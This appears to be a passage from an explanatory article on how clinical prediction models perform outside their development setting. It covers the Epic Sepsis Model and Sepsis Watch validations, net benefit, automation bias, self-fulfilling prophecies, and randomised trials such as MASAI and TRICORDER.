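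Recalibration can also fail within one hospital, because it moves every patient's prediction in the same direction. Dam and colleagues took a model from a Rotterdam hospital that performs no heart surgery and tested it at an Amsterdam university hospital that performs a lot of it. The model predicted death or return to intensive care for 6.8% of patients on average, and the true rate was 5.9%. It predicted 6.0% for heart surgery patients, whose true rate was 2.2%, and 7.6% for everyone else, whose true rate was 9.2%. Lowering the intercept to correct the average would make the predictions worse for patients who didn't have heart surgery, because the model already underestimated their risk.

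Patient mix also affects the AUC, because people who resemble each other are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the outside patients, who were in clinical trials, being more alike.

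### Different definitions and habits

Two hospitals can measure the same outcome differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of models for delirium, a state of sudden confusion common in hospital patients. Some teams examined patients with one of several standard tests, while others reviewed charts afterwards. Some checked once a day and others more often. Recorded delirium rates therefore varied widely, and a model fitted to one team's rate will look miscalibrated against another's.

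In other cases, the outcome a model predicts depends partly on how the hospital is run. The Dynamic Criticality Index uses hospital records to predict whether a child will need intensive care. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, models that had done very well on data from many hospitals did much worse at a single one. The researchers think this is probably because a child's transfer to intensive care depends on free beds, nurses and local protocols as well as on illness. When they rebuilt the models with the same method on that hospital's own data, the new models performed excellently.

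Inputs also vary with local habits. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, also cited by Van Calster and colleagues, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy. When Dam and colleagues chose inputs that would work across their three hospitals, they left out counts of how often staff had taken a measurement. Doctors tend to order more tests when they are worried, so these counts depend partly on the doctor's behaviour.

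Better measurement at a new hospital can even make a model less accurate. If the kidney team built its model on imprecise blood pressure readings, the model would give blood pressure too little weight for a hospital that measures it carefully.

### The same hospital, years later

A model can also lose accuracy over time without being moved to a new hospital. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6% when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while better anaesthesia and surgery may have reduced deaths. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so monitoring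 it alone would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers built models to predict acute kidney injury using data from patients at American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on later patients up to 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but the regression, random forest and neural network models all increasingly overestimated risk as the injury became less common.

The AUC can also fall. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. Collection of the second set ended 11 months after collection of the first, but the two periods overlapped, so time may not fully explain the difference.

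### How much is usually lost?

Some models lose little accuracy at a new hospital. Dam and colleagues built a separate model at each of three Dutch hospitals and tested it at the other two. At the Amsterdam university hospital, the local model had an AUC of 0.765, and the two outside models had 0.697 and 0.705. Most of that gap came from heart surgery patients. Among the rest, the outside models lost only 0.01 to 0.02. The model from OLVG, a large Amsterdam teaching hospital, lost almost nothing in Rotterdam, while the Rotterdam model lost 0.05 at OLVG. OLVG treats heart surgery patients as well as the kinds of patients seen in Rotterdam, so its model had already been trained on patients like Rotterdam's.

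Other intensive care studies are also encouraging. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* found higher AUCs in single-centre studies than in multicentre ones, but it also cites a study of 107,000 admissions to 15 hospitals in which calibration stayed strong, including on later patients. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* lists several models that were developed on one American hospital's records and also performed well on other datasets. In the neurosurgical review, externally validated models had an average AUC no lower than that of the other models.

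These results are good evidence that a large loss is not inevitable. They are weaker evidence that a typical model will stay accurate at a new hospital, since researchers may be less likely to publish failures, and a test at a similar hospital is easier to pass. A study with too few patients can also miss a real loss. Zech and colleagues found no significant loss in two of their five comparisons, but both involved the Indiana data, which contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

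Most of the reassuring figures are AUCs, but Van Calster and colleagues and Collins and colleagues both consider calibration more likely than AUC to worsen. A hospital that sees a stable AUC should still check whether the predicted risks match the observed event rates.

### One general test or many local ones?

Researchers disagree about what external validation proves. Many treat it as the test that a model must pass before anyone uses it. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* calls independent validation at several centres "the non-negotiable minimum standard", largely because models can learn shortcuts. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for a serious infection in dialysis patients, sets a stricter standard, requiring independent validation on newly recruited patients, full calibration figures, and proof of better patient outcomes. None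 of the seven models it found met this standard, so clinics that applied it would have no model to use for now.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that no model is permanently validated, because patients, measurements and treatments keep changing. They still want more external validation, at many sites. They advise developers to collect data from several hospitals and test the model on each one after fitting it to data from the others. A hospital should then run its own test before adopting the model, and monitor and update it afterwards. They object to journals that require an external validation in every development article, because a team can satisfy the rule by reporting one favourable setting.

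In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it on current patients without using its predictions in their care, adjust it with the data collected, and repeat the tests for as long as it is in use. In their view, a model that predicts readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai should arouse suspicion, because care in those places is so different. They also note that the developer of a widely used sepsis model responded to criticism by promising to tune it to each hospital. Futoma, Simons and colleagues, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, had similarly argued that insisting on broad generalisability can lead people to overlook models that would be useful in one place.

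Local testing is a good idea, but many hospitals would struggle to do it. A common rule of thumb, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, is to include at least 100 to 200 patients with the event. Testing the kidney model would therefore require 1,000 to 2,000 patients at the original hospital, but 5,000 to 10,000 on the ward where the injury is rarer. If that ward admits 2,000 patients a year, the test will take 2.5 to 5 years, and the model may have drifted by then. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model. That is plausible for a simple change of intercept, but a small sample can't show whether the predicted risks are right for each kind of patient.

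Hospitals also have to pay for equipment, in addition to staff to monitor the results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes free software, installed at six Canadian hospitals, that can run image models silently and then monitor them. Each site still needs its own connection to the image archive and access to powerful graphics processors. Two of the six use it on current patients, and the other four mainly analyse stored images. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated about 15% of the reports they received. They looked more often at flagged or disputed cases, so their ratings are not a fair measure of accuracy.

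*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly suggests matching the test to the planned use. A hospital that builds a model for itself can test it on later patients and then run a silent trial. Validation elsewhere becomes important when other hospitals want to use the model.

Even for a single hospital, though, an outside test can reveal a flaw that a local test would miss. The hip fracture model performed respectably on patients from the hospitals whose data trained it, because the scanner and the urgency of the order were associated with fractures there. It would therefore have passed a local test. If one of those hospitals then bought a new scanner, repeated testing might catch the failure, but only after the model had started giving wrong answers about real patients.

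## What did independent tests of a widely used sepsis model find?

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when researchers published the first independent test of it in 2021. The model predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

Epic Systems has about 41% of the American market for inpatient record systems, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The first version is a regression formula that calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic built the model on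 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

The model came with the record system, so it was easy to install. The researchers who later tested it blamed this and loose federal regulation for its spread, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hospitals also had reason to want it, since guidelines strongly recommend screening inpatients for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had given some health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its algorithms. Fierce Healthcare reported that the sepsis model had 170 customers by 2021, many of them running several hospitals.

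### The Michigan test

The University of Michigan's hospital was one of these customers. A team there compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, and gave these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
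| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the alerts were correct (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also missed 67% of the cases (1,709 of 2,552).

Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", but that misreads its AUC of 0.63. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly. A model that never sent an alert would have classified about 93% correctly, which is why accuracy is a poor measure for an uncommon condition.

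The most useful alerts were for the 183 patients who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Jercich and others mistakenly wrote that the model caught 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but it must have caught a larger share of them. Epic fairly defended the model by citing the 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have overlooked, but the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them.

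Epic objected mainly that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it missed in the study, and its AUC would still have been 0.63. When a later study found that the model's alerts were less timely, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the threshold in that study was several points higher than most customers used. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that no threshold gave both timely alerts and an acceptable number of false ones.

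Epic also denied that the model was secret, since customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. That access helps hospitals that already have the software, but not outside researchers. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes the Michigan team as finding only limited public information on the model's performance.

### What counts as sepsis, and from when?

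Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It therefore trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

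Timing matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at noon, the order pushes the patient's score over the threshold at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. The model would be credited with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected an infection when the score rose.

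Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 2024, again at Michigan. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports their results. The model's AUC was 0.62 overall but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues also cite a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That study was done at a different hospital, so the definition of sepsis may not fully explain the higher AUC.

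### Was Michigan unusual?

A later study tested the first version of the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to pick out in people who are already very sick.

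Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so all nine hospitals fell below Epic's range. The link between AUC and sepsis rates depends heavily on two hospitals, where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56. There is little trend among the other seven.

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York then pooled the published tests of all Epic's predictive tools. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites.

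| What the Epic model predicts | AUC according to Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model held up well, so Epic's figures are not always inflated. The sepsis average of 0.65 is less reliable than it looks, because only three of the 22 studies concerned sepsis. Two of those came from the University of Michigan, and the nine-hospital study supplied 87% of the patients. The results also varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to what any one of them should expect.

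Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The company said hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had independently validated that model at four health systems.

### The second version

Epic released the new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. It also uses a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires a marked decline in organ function around the time of a suspected infection.

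The validation that Epic mentioned is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes their favourable findings here more convincing. The new study covered 227,091 patient encounters at health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The new version of the model sent the alerts while the old one ran silently.

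The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. The new model was better at every site and every threshold. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, its AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

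Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, though an early warning is less useful for someone who is septic on arrival.

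The new AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the new one included emergency visits, many of them short. People who go home from the emergency department rarely have sepsis and are easy to rank below those who do, which raises the AUC. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the new model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, where 68% of the 198,494 encounters were emergency visits without admission. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

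Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis. The positive predictive values are for a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alerts.

| Definition of sepsis | Cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Medicare quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |

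Changing the definition of sepsis changed the AUC by 0.09, even though the model and patients were the same. The Medicare definition gave the highest AUC but not the highest positive predictive value, because fewer than half as many cases met it as met Sepsis-3.

The evaluation method can matter even more. Most studies judge a model by its highest score during each hospital stay, but clinicians receive repeated predictions and must decide about each alert as it arrives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on 31,951 hospital encounters in the Tufts Medicine system, using the new model without local training. Judged by stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Judged every hour on whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, it had an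 average AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. Other teams found better results for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues, for example, reported an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours. Local training may account for some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged the AUC hour by hour, which excludes any accuracy a model gains from the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival.

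### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch seems to have performed much better outside the health system where it was developed. It is a neural network trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015, and Duke has used it in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

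This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work at a new place several years later, but the test was not independent because most of the researchers worked at Duke.

The Ohio test also doesn't show that Sepsis Watch is more accurate than Epic's model. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, defines sepsis as a blood culture order combined with two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, and one sign of organ damage. It doesn't require antibiotics, whereas Sepsis-3, as used in the study by Wong and colleagues, does. The Ohio test also covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. The test of Epic's model included patients who developed sepsis after days in hospital, which is harder to predict. In Boston, a change of definition alone moved the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, so the gap between the two models could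 easily come from how researchers tested them.

Sepsis Watch and the second version of Epic's model have similar false alert rates. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 16% to 24% of Sepsis Watch's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of Epic's. This comparison is also rough, because the definitions and sepsis rates differ, but it gives a hospital little reason to prefer one model over the other. Only a trial of both on the same patients would show which is better.

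### Use first, evidence later

The first version of Epic's model was on the market for about three years before an independent test appeared. The second version was also widely used before Wong and colleagues published its first multicentre validation in February 2026. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. The model did well in that validation, but most of those hospitals had adopted it before the results were available. Some had probably tested it on their own patients first, as Epic advises.

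More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found bad results and about three years after Epic released a better model. Switching takes some work because Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training. The smallest of Summa's emergency departments had 12,737 encounters in two years, so it would need more than five years to collect enough on its own.

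Nobody knows whether the first version harmed patients overall. Pew notes that no central system collects reports of faulty AI leading to poor care. Epic told Becker's that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale with its model. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improves outcomes. In that study, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues consider the comparison prone to bias because a hospital looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, and those patients are more likely to survive anyway.

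An inaccurate model may still help by making staff pay attention. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a model for children was less accurate than its vendor had claimed. After two emergency departments introduced it, the average wait for antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

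This uncertainty is not a good reason to skip the test, which takes little work compared with dealing with years of false alerts. The Michigan team needed only ten months of records that its hospital already had. Mass General Brigham ran the second version silently for five and a half months before considering whether to show its scores to clinicians.

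## Does an accurate model improve care?

A silent run like the one in Boston measures how well a model predicts, but not whether patients do better once clinicians see its output. Patients benefit only if the prediction leads someone to improve their care in time to help.

Many accurate predictions do not improve care. Some come too late or repeat what clinicians already know, as when the first Epic model flagged sepsis that doctors had begun to treat. Others arrive in time but don't change what clinicians do. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of software that identified people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, who were at high risk of stroke. The software did not lead doctors to start more of these patients on anticoagulants, the drugs that help prevent such strokes.

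A warning alone may also give a doctor too little information to act on. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports a trial of a model that searched health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. Doctors diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients with the model and 12.4% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they ordered no more assessments with the model than without it. When the researchers paired the model with a patient questionnaire, the diagnosis rate was 15.4%.

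Researchers seldom look for this kind of failure. Of the 275 records in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, only 13 included any measure of workflow or care processes.

### Net benefit

Before running a trial, a hospital can estimate whether a model's alerts would be worth acting on. It needs one judgement from its clinicians, which is the risk, p, at which they would just decide to act. A pharmacist who would check a patient's medicines at a 10% risk, but not at a lower one, is accepting nine needless checks to catch one kidney injury. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract false alerts from true ones:

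net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients. The kidney model in the earlier example gave 80 true alerts and 90 false ones among 1,000 patients. At p = 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so the 90 false alerts offset 10 true ones.

| Policy | Injuries caught | Needless checks | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
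| Check patients with an alert | 80 | 90 | 0.07 |

A net benefit of 0.07 means that using the model is worth as much as catching 70 injuries per 1,000 patients with no needless checks. If a missed injury counts as much as nine needless checks, checking everyone has a net benefit of zero, because it catches all 100 injuries but adds 900 needless checks. Compared with checking everyone, the model avoids 810 needless checks but misses 20 injuries, which is equivalent to avoiding 630 needless checks and missing no injuries.

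The net benefit depends on p. The kidney system sends alerts at a 20% risk. If the pharmacists would also act only at 20%, the net benefit is 0.0575. If 10% is the right figure, the hospital should lower the alert threshold to 10%, which would raise the net benefit further as long as the predicted risks are well calibrated. Researchers often plot net benefit over a range of values of p, a method called decision curve analysis that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006.

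Net benefit can also be negative. On the ward where the injury is rarer, the model produces 16 true and 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients. At p = 20%, that gives a net benefit of −0.0085, so the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

However, the formula counts every true alert as a success. If pharmacists ignored half the alerts at random, the 0.07 would fall to 0.035. If their checks prevented no injuries, the formula would still give 0.07, even though the checks would only waste the pharmacists' time.

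### Trusting the output too much

Clinicians can also follow a model when they shouldn't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

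When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among even the most experienced.

These numbers probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. The experiment used no real AI system, nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long. But the experiment shows that years of practice reduce the problem without removing it.

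A model can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Bad advice from people may mislead doctors too. In another experiment, researchers gave doctors the same bad advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Automation bias is a good reason to test clinicians and model together, but whether the combination does more harm than good also depends on how often the model is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

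### Accurate and harmful

A model can harm patients even if it predicts well and clinicians use it as intended. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so these patients would have benefited most from treatment.

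To see how this affects the AUC, suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Predicted survival | Survived when everyone was treated | Survived after the model's introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (untreated) |
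| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Calibration does change in this example, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect.

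Poor calibration after deployment may therefore mean either that the model predicts badly or that the kidney alerts are preventing injuries. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was protecting patients.

The proofs cover a simple case in which each patient is described by one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. In simulations of that case, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared at ordinary treatment effects as well as extreme ones. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors follow a model that recommends against ECMO for stem-cell transplant patients because few have survived, those patients' survival may worsen, and nobody will notice if better machines could now save them.

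Both examples are hypothetical, and how often this happens in practice is unknown. But the conditions for it are not unusual. For example, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

### What randomised trials have found

Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials, published by November 2023, that tested machine learning in the care of real patients. Their review excluded simple regression scores. The main result favoured the AI in 70 trials (81%).

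That success rate deserves some suspicion. Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely, 63% of the trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had only 359 patients. AI did not reliably save time. Among the 52 trials that measured time, work went faster with AI in 18 and slower in 13.

More than half the trials (46) had a main outcome, such as the detection rate, that measures patients' health only indirectly. For example, Sánchez describes a trial of software that highlights polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Among the 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. The increase was mainly in growths smaller than 10 mm. The trial did not measure how many people later developed bowel cancer, so the benefit to patients remains uncertain.

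Later reviews cover more trials, but their findings are broadly similar. The 2025 review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* found 11 trials, five of which reported better clinical outcomes. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 trials that judged only about a fifth to be at low risk of bias.

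*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 8,532 AI-related trials in the main American registry. Many are still planned or under way, so more results should follow. Very few of the registered trials test generative or semi-autonomous systems.

### Breast screening in Sweden

One of the best trials so far is MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. The software marked suspicious areas on the images and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

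Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so they did not find the extra cancers by recalling many more healthy women.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

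The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) presented the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and Gommers and colleagues say the trial was "not powered to show superiority".

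On these figures, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Early treatment may have helped many of these women, while others may have had treatment they never needed. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results can't show how many women fall into each group.

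Still, detecting at least as many cancers with a little over half the reading helps where breast radiologists are scarce. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, mentions a German study in which radiologists who could consult AI also found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

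A British trial of similar quality found no benefit. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or carry on as usual. The device records heart sounds and a 15-second electrocardiogram, then checks them for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

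Over 12 months, practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it. The margin of error was 0.86 to 1.02, so any increase was unlikely to exceed 2%.

The doctors hardly used the AI-enabled stethoscope, recording 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two per 100 patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers as saying that the device added steps and did not connect well with record systems.

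News reports in August 2025 had described the trial as a success. They relied on a conference talk reporting that heart failure was found about twice as often in patients examined with the device as in similar patients at the other practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains that this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors may use the device when they already suspect heart disease, and matching patients on their records may not correct for that. The stethoscope may well help the patients examined with it, but giving it to practices did not increase diagnoses.

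### Which design can show what?

The MASAI trial could randomise individual women because a radiologist can read one mammogram with AI and the next without it. The effect of alerts on a ward is harder to confine to one arm of a trial. A pharmacist who receives kidney alerts for half her patients may start watching the other half more closely, which would hide some of the alerts' benefit.

A cluster trial avoids this by randomising whole wards, practices or clinicians, as TRICORDER did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best way to show that deploying a model is safe. It needs more patients, because those in the same cluster tend to resemble each other and so each one adds less information. The effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 patients, 50 per doctor,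 and a correlation of only 0.02, the effective sample size is about 505.

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* made this kind of adjustment to a trial of AI that looks for weak pumping of the heart, counting the trial's 22,641 patients as 12,216. When the paper pooled this trial with two others, the AI still increased new diagnoses by 36%, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 64%.

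In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the model and switches to it in random order until all have it. This suits a hospital group that has already decided to install the model everywhere. Sánchez describes such a trial at four stroke centres, where software detected blocked brain arteries on scans and alerted the team through a group message. Among the 243 patients treated, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software.

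The AI periods in such a trial come later on average, so researchers have to separate the model's effect from anything else that improved over the same months, which is difficult with only four hospitals. The stroke trial was also designed to measure delays, not how well patients recovered.

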